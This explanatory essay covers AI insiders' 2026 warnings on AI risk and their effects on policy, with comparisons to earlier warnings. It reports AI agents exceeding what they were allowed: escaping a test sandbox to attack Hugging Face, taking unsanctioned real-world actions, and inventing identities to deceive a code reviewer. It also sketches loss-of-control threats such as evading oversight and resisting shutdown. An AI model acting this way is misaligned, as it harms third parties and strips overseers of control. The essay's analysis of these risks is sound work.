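# How warnings from frontier AI developers changed the public debate on AI safety

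## Who counts as an insider, and what did insiders say in 2026?

Scientists and campaigners were warning about advanced artificial intelligence long before today's leading AI companies existed. Most of them were outside the industry, working as university researchers, in campaign groups or, in a few later cases, as public officials. Their gravest warning was that people might build machines more capable than themselves and then fail to control them. In 2026 the best-known versions of this warning came from people who build the systems. In July more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies signed a public statement asking for the means to slow development down. On 8 September a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, with a post that drew more than 100 million views. Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called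 on the whole industry to slow down.

Warnings from people who build frontier AI are hard to weigh as evidence. Builders have seen things that outsiders have not, but they may also own shares in AI companies or compete with firms that a slowdown would restrict. It can also be hard to say who counts as a builder. Some of the most famous insiders left their companies years ago, and one of the most famous critics of the AI race now runs a company competing in it.

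### Three terms

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. In 2026 these include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The term excludes firms that only build products on top of those models, as well as Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. In June, Anthropic proposed duties for frontier developers in *Policy on the AI Exponential*: to test their models and publish a summary of the results, to report regularly on the risks they run, and to have at least one qualified independent evaluator review those reports.

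Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. A system that misbehaves until an engineer switches it off has not escaped control. Axios explained in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) that AI would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown before people could no longer stop it. Axios also cited the 2026 International AI Safety Report, in which a large panel of scientists judged that current systems cannot cause loss of control. The panel made that judgement early in the year, before the incidents of the summer.

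Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent catastrophe. Most of the insiders of 2026 had in mind a catastrophe caused by loss of control, but either can happen without the other. People could lose control of a system that does large but recoverable damage, and a malicious person could use a perfectly obedient AI to make a weapon that kills everyone. People in the field often estimate the probability of catastrophe, which they call "p(doom)". There is no established method for calculating it, and two people who give a number may have different outcomes and time frames in mind.

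### Who is speaking

An insider is an executive, employee or recent former employee of a frontier developer. Executives such as Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI decide when their companies train and release models. An executive who warns about the pace of development is partly describing his own decisions, so people may ask why he does not change them. Serving employees can rarely stop a training run, and they risk dismissal if they criticise their employer. Former employees speak more freely, but their knowledge starts to go out of date once they leave.

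Outside critics have not built the systems in question. Academics bring expertise and often independence, campaigners bring an organisation and a demand, and regulators and other officials bring powers that nobody else in the debate has. On 4 September 2026, the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI safety published a letter through the New York State Assembly (2026). They urged the companies to work together on pacing development, and thought such coordination was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe. Amodei proposed something similar in an essay eight days later. Comparing what happened after the letter and after the essay is a reasonable way to examine whether the speaker makes a difference.

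Several well-known figures fit two of these groups. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, is a university scientist who also worked at Google for about ten years. He left in May 2023 to talk freely about the dangers of AI. Not all former insiders warn of existential risk. Timnit Gebru co-led an AI ethics team at Google until December 2020, when she left in a dispute over a paper on the harms of large language models. She says Google fired her; Google said it had accepted her resignation. She has since run a research institute outside the industry, and she regards talk of extinction as a distraction from the harm AI does now. Musk, by contrast, is now an executive with a product that competes with OpenAI's. He helped found OpenAI in 2015, left its board in 2018, and in March 2023 signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

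The sensible rule is to classify each statement, rather than each person, by the position the speaker held at the time. Under this rule, Hinton spoke as a departed employee in 2023 and speaks as an academic in 2026, with knowledge of Google that is three years old. Musk is hard to classify even under this rule, because he had registered xAI a few weeks before he signed the pause letter and so was already more than an outside critic.

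### The summer's incidents and the July letter

The warnings of 2026 followed real events. In July, during a test of their hacking skills, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that pursue a task over many steps without a person directing each one) escaped their closed test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face's infrastructure. Nobody had asked them to do this. The law firm Holland & Knight, in *AI Pacing Agreements*, calls it the first verifiable case of a major laboratory losing control of its own model during a structured evaluation. It doesn't meet the stricter definition of losing control given above, because people could still stop it. Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune, in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, that models Anthropic was testing had also taken unsanctioned actions in the real world.

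Employees of the frontier developers released their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July. That day, akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the signatory list in *Pacing the Frontier*, which shows 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Nolan (2026) put the total above 1,200 the next day in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and by September it had passed 1,300.

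The Decoder explained the signatories' reasoning in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The leading companies believe they are close to automating AI research, which may make capabilities advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing down together do not exist. The signatories therefore wanted the US government to help build those tools, both technical and political. They wanted to be able to slow down if that ever became necessary, but did not ask for a pause. The Decoder also noted that they disagreed among themselves.

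The headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which each company gains by racing whatever the others do, although all of them would be better off if all slowed down. If the companies are really in that position, an employee can warn about the race and keep taking part in it without contradiction, since stopping alone would achieve little. But a company with a comfortable lead could perhaps slow down without losing much, in which case the dilemma would be an excuse for continuing to race.

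Amodei and other senior executives signed the July letter, so it was not a staff revolt against management. OpenAI published a supporting comment, reproduced in thezvi's newsletter post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, saying it expected that "at some point in the future" AI development might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Even so, almost a quarter of the people on the early list of signatories withheld their names.

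### Coxon's resignation and the replies from serving staff

Executives made further statements over the following weeks. On 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. According to Nolan, he called a race towards it risky and favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules. He also held that developers would need more powerful AI to make later AI safe, which is an argument for continuing development.

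Coxon posted his resignation two days later, on Tuesday 8 September, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He was 27, a mathematician by training, and had spent three years on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its general knowledge. He had worked at OpenAI for most of that time and at Anthropic for the last four months.

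Coxon's thread, which TheWrap quoted at length in *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026), combines testimony, accusation and forecast. He wrote that the people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound measured in the press express fear in private. Only someone with inside access can report that. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic "is acting responsibly." In his account, many people at OpenAI had not taken in the stakes, while people at Anthropic understood them well but had locked themselves into a race because they trusted nobody else to win it. He expected superhuman systems soon that could hack anything and acquire real power and resources. An insider knows more than the public about the next model or two, but not obviously more about what happens after that.

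International Business Times, in *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, quotes him telling CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction because they are not intelligent enough to outsmart people at the necessary level. He feared a future system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it. He told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, and told WIRED that colleagues at Anthropic called the next year or two "crunch time".

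Axios called Jacob Coxon a whistleblower in the headline of its *Scoop* (2026), which reported that he had left two months before his shares would have vested. He had not exposed hidden misconduct, although the word suggests it. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* relays his statement to Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He worried that it would have to cut corners as the pressure to race grew. He was therefore criticizing Anthropic for taking part in the race at all, and people who took his post for a report of broken safety rules misread it.

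His proposals were less specific than his fears. He urged researchers at the companies to "call for different conditions". According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, he also thought that formal pacing agreements between rivals, or a temporary ban on some advances in capability, might be needed. Those measures go beyond the July letter, whose signatories had asked only for the ability to slow down.

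Employees had resigned in this way before, including at Anthropic. Mrinank Sharma, who led the company's safeguards research team, had left on 9 February with a letter that drew on the poets Rilke and William Stafford. NDTV's *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'* described the letter as cryptic. Coxon was blunter, and colleagues who were staying publicly agreed with him, which seldom happens when an employee leaves.

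Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. "Jacob is correct here," he replied, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the probability above 10% within the next decade. He also said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and was not clearly on track to get one. TheWrap presented his reply as confirmation of what Coxon had written. It did confirm what Coxon said about insiders' beliefs, but Hubinger disagreed with Coxon's accusation. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, and he rated the risk from present models as low. Coxon's "by the end of the decade" means 2030, while Hubinger's "within the next decade" runs to 2036.

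The 10% figure had been around for years. Nolan points to a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by AI Impacts, a research group, in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was specifically about humans losing control. Hubinger's estimate is a stronger claim than the survey's because he set a deadline of ten years and the survey question set none. The other difference in September 2026 was that the figure came from a named employee of a company building the technology.

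Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight research team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, perhaps in the next few years, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He gave no probability of his own. He wrote that developers continue because of commercial incentives and because they think less responsible developers would otherwise get there first. Developers can't program an AI's behaviour the way they program ordinary software. They have methods that nudge a model towards better behaviour, but none that reliably fixes its aims. To the extent that a plan exists, it is to make AI systems good enough at alignment to align their successors better than people can align today's models.

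Marks's remark about seniority is hard to check. He offered no survey, and senior people may simply talk about the subject more. He also wrote that many staff "desperately want to slow down" and that this was the intent of the July letter, but the letter called for the option to slow down. Both readings are probably right, and the wording left room for people who wanted very different things. Marks was staying at Anthropic because he hoped his safety research would make the worst outcomes less likely.

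### Amodei's essay of 12 September

In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move very slowly, and his company proposed legal duties for developers. In September, he called for AI development itself to slow down, and gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, because AI systems were increasingly helping to build the next generation. The second was that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of misaligned agents would do. He conceded that the attack caused little damage, but worried that within 6 to 12 months a comparable group might be able to take over much of the internet's computing and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in losses.

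He then explained why he had seen little sense in a pause when campaigners and scientists proposed one in 2023. He did not see what anyone would do with the extra time, because the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their alignment, he argued, was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show the relevant failures, he said, and researchers can learn from them. He argued that if a slowdown gave developers even one or two more years before models reach critical levels of capability, and they used that time for alignment work, the danger would fall greatly. His argument is reasonably convincing for laboratory research, but less so for building the institutions needed for a coordinated slowdown, which also takes time. The July signatories had complained that these institutions did not exist,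 and starting to build them in 2023 would have helped even though the models were primitive.

His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take in strict order. In the first, each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei names METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, as a candidate, and compares the arrangement to the supervisors who sit inside some banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others. The step comes first because it makes any later promise verifiable. In a prisoner's dilemma, no company will slow down unless it can tell whether its rivals are doing the same. The step would also create a new group of critics who know a company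 from the inside but don't work for it.

The second step is for companies in democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat such a pact as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, which the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids. Existing exemptions, it says, offer only partial protection. Amodei accepts that some of the coordination will need government support. In the third step, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance. Amodei did not want China to gain from a slowdown, and The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* that he paired the proposal with continued restrictions on the sale of advanced chips.

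Training would continue under these proposals, and Amodei expected progress to "still seem fast". He and Coxon disagree about what Anthropic is for. Coxon described the decision to enter the race as "a hubristic gamble". Amodei thinks a careful company at the front can pull the others towards better habits, which he calls a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, he rejected the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that the size of the risk depends on how people build the systems. He called a halt infeasible and undesirable, and outlined legislation that would include risk assessments, audits and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

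The other executives answered the September essay quickly and briefly. Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier, which OpenAI had described in July as a future need, and said that his company would adopt embedded evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India noted in *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* that neither reply fully endorsed the plan. Musk soon added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold new capabilities back from the public (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto lists Hassabis among the supporters and records that President Trump said no. The executives therefore agreed on the diagnosis, and two companies agreed on the first step.

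Outside critics were less receptive. Dave Karpf, an academic who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, accepted that a commercial race makes the dangers worse. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to letting the industry police itself and noted that Amodei's company was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow.

### Attention, belief, law and conduct

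A warning can have several effects, and success at one is little evidence of success at the others. Attention is the easiest to observe. Coxon's post passed 115 million views within about a day, and Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), wrote that an esoteric argument had become a gut-level question for lawmakers, investors and millions of ordinary people. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, noted that others had said the same thing before Coxon, so the content alone cannot explain the size of the audience. Perhaps the speaker cannot explain it either, because the post followed two months of news about AI agents breaking into companies and appeared on the same day that OpenAI was briefing reporters on a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models.

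A change in belief is a change in what people think is true, or in how likely they think it is. View counts do not measure this, because someone may read the thread and conclude that it is advertising for a very powerful product. Coxon plainly expected that reaction, since he wrote that the thread was not a marketing stunt. Others may take the incidents seriously without taking up the extinction claim. The security experts whom Hall (2026) interviewed for *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* responded in roughly this way, and argued for tighter oversight instead of panic. Detecting a change in belief requires asking comparable people the same question before and after.

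ABC Color reported in *Políticos y expertos alertan de riesgos de la IA* (2026) that several members of Congress responded to Coxon's post by using it to promote bills they were already working on. When a law passes after a warning, the warning may therefore have been a major cause, or it may have affected only the timing. The state lawmakers who wrote on 4 September had passed their laws before Coxon was known outside the industry.

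The last effect is on what companies do, as distinct from what their executives endorse, and its causes are the hardest to separate. OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some training before Coxon resigned. Nolan attributes this partly to the growing concern that the July letter expressed, while Holland & Knight describe OpenAI's pause as the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack. But on the day of Coxon's post, OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

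## What did earlier warnings achieve, from outside the companies and from inside?

Academics, officials, executives and employees had all issued prominent warnings about advanced AI before September 2026. The table lists eight of these warnings by date, with what the people involved lost by speaking, what they asked for and what governments did in the following twelve months.

Eight cases are too few to show whether governments listen more to insiders than to outsiders. Four of the warnings came within ten weeks in the spring of 2023, so any government step later that year could have been a response to all of them or to none. The main alternative explanation is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. It gave millions of people, including legislators, direct experience of what such systems could do. A senator who took up AI in May 2023 may have been responding to a scientist's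 resignation or to his own experience of using a chatbot to draft a speech.

| Warning | Who spoke, and at what cost | Request | Government steps within twelve months | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Mostly academics and technologists; little cost | Six-month halt to training beyond GPT-4, or a moratorium | No moratorium. US voluntary commitments and executive order, Bletchley summit, agreement on the EU's AI Act | ChatGPT and GPT-4; EU law in preparation since 2021 |
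| Hinton leaves Google, May 2023 | Departed employee; gave up a senior post at 75 | No detailed programme | As above | As above, plus the pause letter |
| Altman's Senate testimony, May 2023 | Serving chief executive; no immediate cost | A licensing agency for the most capable models | No agency; otherwise as above | As above |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Executives and academics together; little cost | That the world treat extinction risk as a priority | As above; the European Commission's president quoted it | As above; leaders had already begun meeting executives |
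| "Right to Warn", June 2024 | 13 current and former employees; risk to careers and shares | Four promises from companies about criticism | Senate hearing and a federal whistleblower bill, but no federal law | Press reports on OpenAI's exit agreements |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Mostly academics and public figures; little cost, except perhaps to serving staff | A conditional ban on superintelligence | No major government adopted a ban | Rivalry with China and a US government hostile to regulation may explain the inaction |
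| International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | Scientists; little cost | No policy demand | No clear step so far | Incidents that summer overtook it |
| UK AI Security Institute's incident report, August 2026 | Government testers; admitted their own errors | Tighter testing controls and better basic security | UK amendment on AI incidents; the twelve months are not over | OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents; the September warnings |

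### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Its less famous proposals for policymakers included new regulators, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks for AI-generated material, audits, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

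The letter was mostly a warning from outside the companies, but it drew some authority from inside them. OpenAI had recently written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems. The letter replied, "We agree. That point is now." Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field, signed the letter, as his institute, Mila, announced in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign it.

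No developer announced the pause the letter asked for, and no government imposed one. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 of them. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause. The signatories wanted attention from developers, regulators and the public. One computer scientist, Moshe Vardi, "disagreed with almost every line", and another, Ricardo Baeza-Yates, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious, since a company that slows down alone may fall behind. Alan Winfield, who studies robot ethics, expected a good deal from regulators but nothing from the signatures themselves.

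The study is a student course paper without peer review, and the people who responded may differ from those who did not. The interviews also took place after it was clear that the letter had attracted enormous attention worldwide and that there would be no pause, which may have influenced how interviewees remembered their original aims. Still, most of them did not share the letter's existential fears, and many were more worried about misinformation, jobs or the concentration of power. Their accounts are specific enough to undermine the common reading of the letter as thousands of experts predicting the apocalypse and demanding a halt.

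Struckman and Kupiec credit the letter with helping to make AI's risks almost as mainstream as AI itself. They also describe the commercial competition that preceded it. Microsoft's chief executive had declared that "a race starts today" when he launched a search engine built on OpenAI's technology, and Google's management had announced a "Code Red". The letter therefore reached people who were already paying attention. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, notes that ChatGPT's release significantly changed surveyed researchers' views about progress towards human-level AI. It probably changed politicians' views at least as much, since they follow the research less closely.

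### Three warnings from insiders in one month

Geoffrey Hinton's resignation from Google became public on 1 May 2023. He was 75 and had reason to retire at his age, so he gave up less than a mid-career researcher would have. He said that Google had acted responsibly, and his complaint was about the technology and the competition to build it. He thought companies should not scale up their systems further until they knew whether they could control them. His influence on governments is particularly hard to trace because he offered no detailed policy that could be compared with what they did.

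Sam Altman, by contrast, brought a proposal to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May. He said Congress should create an agency to license AI models above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke licences. Gary Marcus, an academic and persistent critic of the industry, testified alongside him and also asked for a new agency and for safety reviews before release. This is about the closest thing on record to a fair comparison of an insider and an outsider, since the two men made similar requests to the same senators on the same morning. Altman received most of the attention. Senator Dick Durbin remarked that he could not recall large companies coming before senators to plead for regulation, and Senator John Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to run the agency.

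Altman got a warm hearing because he was an unusual speaker, and perhaps a longer one than Marcus would have had alone. But Congress did not create an agency, and neither man got the law he wanted. By 2025, Altman had turned against mandatory government approval.

Two weeks after the hearing, the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories called for the risk of human extinction from AI to be treated as "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune (2023) counted over 300 signatories, including Altman. Thai PBS World counted more than 350 and listed Hinton, Bengio, the chief executives of DeepMind and Anthropic, and executives from Microsoft and Google.

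The extinction statement and the pause letter made different requests, so a difference in their impact could come from the request as easily as from the executives' signatures. The pause letter named an action, a deadline and a fallback, while the extinction statement named a priority and left everyone free to decide what followed from it. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement but not the pause letter or campaigners' 2025 proposal to ban superintelligence. The extinction statement would have restricted them least of the three, but they may simply have thought a pause unwise, as Amodei later said he had.

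The statement did not produce agreement among specialists either, so a government that consulted experts after May 2023 could still get very different answers. Field surveyed 111 AI researchers and practitioners, about a tenth of those he approached. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 43% thought people generally overstated those risks, and 42% thought AI better than the best human scientists was too far away to worry about. The sample is small, and it includes safety researchers recruited through a fellowship, which if anything would make it more worried than the profession as a whole.

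### What governments did in 2023

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the White House, with no penalties for breaking them. They promised to test models before release and have outsiders do some of the testing, to share information about risks, to protect their models from theft, and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content.

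President Biden went further on 30 October with an executive order, an instruction to the federal government that needs no vote in Congress. It required developers to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. No known model had yet reached that threshold, so the requirements applied to the next generation of models.

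The British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in a declaration that recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also backed an international scientific report led by Bengio. Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the government. In *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, traces the institute to the commitments at Bletchley and calls it the first of its kind.

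Those who issued the warnings did not get the pause or the licensing they had most prominently asked for. The measures governments did adopt look a good deal like the proposals in the second half of the pause letter, which included tracking of capable systems, watermarking and outside audits. Researchers had discussed such ideas for years, so the resemblance does not prove that governments took them from the letter. It still counts against the view that the outsiders asked for something impossible and the insiders for something practical, and so does the failure of Altman's proposal for a licensing agency.

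There is better evidence that the warnings changed what leaders talked about. Price (2023) observes in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that existential risk had come up in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament before the Bletchley summit. The clearest case is from September 2023, when Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement almost in full in her annual address to the Parliament. But the EU's AI Act, which she was promoting, had been proposed in April 2021, and ChatGPT had already prompted legislators to add rules for general-purpose models. She used the statement to support a law she would have promoted anyway.

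A film is another possible cause of Biden's order. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told reporters that the president had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI, and that it gave him more to worry about.

### Did company leaders open doors that academics could not?

The timing of events gives this claim some support. On 4 May 2023, three days after Hinton's resignation became public, Vice-President Kamala Harris received the chief executives of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House, and Biden dropped in. Altman dined with about 60 members of the House of Representatives the evening before his Senate testimony. On 24 May, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in Downing Street, and the official account of the meeting mentioned existential threats. Within about two weeks, Sunak announced the summit. DW's *Top AI executives warn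 of 'risk of extinction'* reports that the Center for AI Safety timed the extinction statement to coincide with a meeting of US and EU officials in Sweden, and that Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner, planned to see Altman in San Francisco the following month.

Very few academics could have arranged those meetings in five weeks. But the executives had most of this access before they signed anything. The Downing Street meeting came six days before the extinction statement. Breton and Altman expected to discuss how OpenAI would comply with the AI Act, as a regulator would with any large company it is about to regulate. Meta was among the seven companies at the White House in July, even though its leaders did not sign the extinction statement and its chief scientist dismissed the fear of extinction. Governments wanted promises about frontier models that only the companies training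 them could make.

Academics also gained access to politicians, usually a little later than company executives. Biden met a group of researchers and campaigners in San Francisco on 20 June. Bengio and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had signed the pause letter, testified alongside Amodei on 25 July, before the subcommittee that had heard Altman. In June the British government put Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, in charge of the taskforce that became AISI. He had published an essay in April urging the world to slow the race to "God-like AI". The government had announced £100 million for the taskforce on 24 April, before Hinton resigned and Altman testified.

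Executives reached heads of government faster, and some of them told those leaders that the technology might be catastrophic. That probably made it easier for politicians to repeat the idea without sounding eccentric. But the record does not show that the warnings got executives the meetings, and it certainly does not show that their knowledge of the technology did.

Price gives an example in which insiders' knowledge counted for very little. In January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the Space Shuttle's booster rockets, argued for hours that NASA should not launch *Challenger* because rubber seals might fail in the cold. Under pressure from NASA officials, their managers overruled them, and seven people died. Unlike any outside critic, the engineers had designed the system, but they had no power to stop the launch. Price adds that NASA at least had an institution responsible for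 weighing such advice, whereas nobody had one for AI in 2023.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

In 2024, current and former employees of AI companies tried to get some protection for using their inside knowledge. They published their letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), on 4 June. Of the 13 signatories, 11 worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the other two worked or had worked at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Bengio, Hinton and Russell endorsed the letter from outside the companies.

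The signatories listed human extinction among the dangers, but most of their argument concerned information. They said companies knew much more than the public about the capabilities and risks of their systems, and had only weak duties to share what they knew with governments. Employees could have disclosed it, but confidentiality agreements stopped them. Ordinary whistleblower law did not help much, because it protects people who report illegal acts, and much of what worried the signatories was legal.

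They asked the companies not to use contracts or employees' shares to punish criticism about risk, and to give staff an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked the companies to let staff raise concerns in public as long as trade secrets stayed protected, and not to retaliate against anyone who disclosed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

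Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement when he left, although he expected this to cost him shares that made up most of his family's wealth. Few people had heard of him, however, and the public response was far smaller than it had been to the extinction statement, whose famous signatories, including executives, had risked almost nothing.

The politicians who responded focused more on whistleblowing than on extinction. William Saunders, another signatory, testified to the Senate in September 2024 at a hearing on insiders' perspectives. That same month, California's governor vetoed a safety bill that included whistleblower protections. In May 2025, within the twelve months, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers. California enacted protections for some employees of frontier developers in September 2025, just after the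 twelve months ended.

The letter deserves only part of the credit. Reporters had revealed OpenAI's restrictive exit agreements in May 2024, and the company had begun to release former employees from them before the letter appeared. VentureBeat also connects the letter with other events at OpenAI, including the departures of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led its work on controlling superintelligent systems, and the creation of a new safety committee a week earlier. Even so, the letter's request was narrow enough for a legislator to turn into a clause of a bill. Of the insider warnings before 2026, this one came closest to producing a law that resembled its request.

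### The reversal of 2025

Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three weeks later his vice-president, JD Vance, told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The US and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute that February, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June.

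Most of the people who had issued warnings in 2023 had not changed their minds. Hinton, one of the most prominent, won the Nobel Prize in Physics in October 2024 and used the occasion to repeat his concerns. If governments responded mainly to the authority of the speaker, US policy should not have reversed just as he gained more authority than ever. The election explains the reversal better, along with fear of Chinese competition and the new administration's belief that regulation would slow American companies.

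The reversal was only partial. The EU's AI Act stayed in force, AISI kept testing models, and Bengio's panel kept writing its reports. These had a statute, a budget or an international mandate behind them, while Biden's order had depended on one president. A warning that persuades a head of government can produce fast results, as in 2023, but a successor can quickly undo them.

### Warnings from outside, 2025 and 2026

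The Future of Life Institute tried again on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*). This time the signatories wanted a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists an unusually wide group of signatories, including Bengio, Hinton, Russell, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. The institute's newsletter added that researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed. The total eventually passed 134,000, more than four times the 31,810 shown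 on the institute's page for the pause letter.

No major government adopted the ban within a year. The statement had more signatures and a broader political coalition than the pause letter, and it appeared when AI was far more capable, but it had less visible effect on policy. That makes it less likely that the pause letter caused the burst of activity in 2023. A likelier explanation is that governments had just noticed AI and had no policy on it, so almost any prominent statement could help shape what came next. By late 2025 the US government had a policy, and the signatories were asking it to do the opposite.

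The second International AI Safety Report, again led by Bengio with more than 100 experts, was published in February 2026. By design, it assessed the evidence without recommending policies. It is difficult to name a government decision that resulted from it. Such a report may influence policy slowly, by giving officials a common set of facts to argue from, and that influence would not show up in a twelve-month test. The summer's incidents also made the report dated within months.

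AISI, the British testing institute, had one of those incidents itself. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 test runs in which AI agents from several developers tried to solve a cyber-security challenge. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented identities to persuade a human reviewer, who refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. It also admitted that it had contributed by leaving internet access open and safety filters off, misconfiguring some of the tasks, and having no live monitoring designed to catch this behaviour.

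Narayan, the minister responsible, was not alarmed at first. He told The Indian Express in early August that identifying new behaviour like this was exactly what AISI was for. In a statement to Parliament on 7 September, he grouped the institute's incident with those at OpenAI and Anthropic and warned of a significant risk to public safety and national security if AI's capabilities outpaced the means of controlling it. Jacob Coxon resigned the next day, so his post cannot explain the change of tone. Narayan also cited £115 million for AI biosecurity and for a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The money was part of a wider Defence Investment Plan, so the incidents may have had nothing to do with it.

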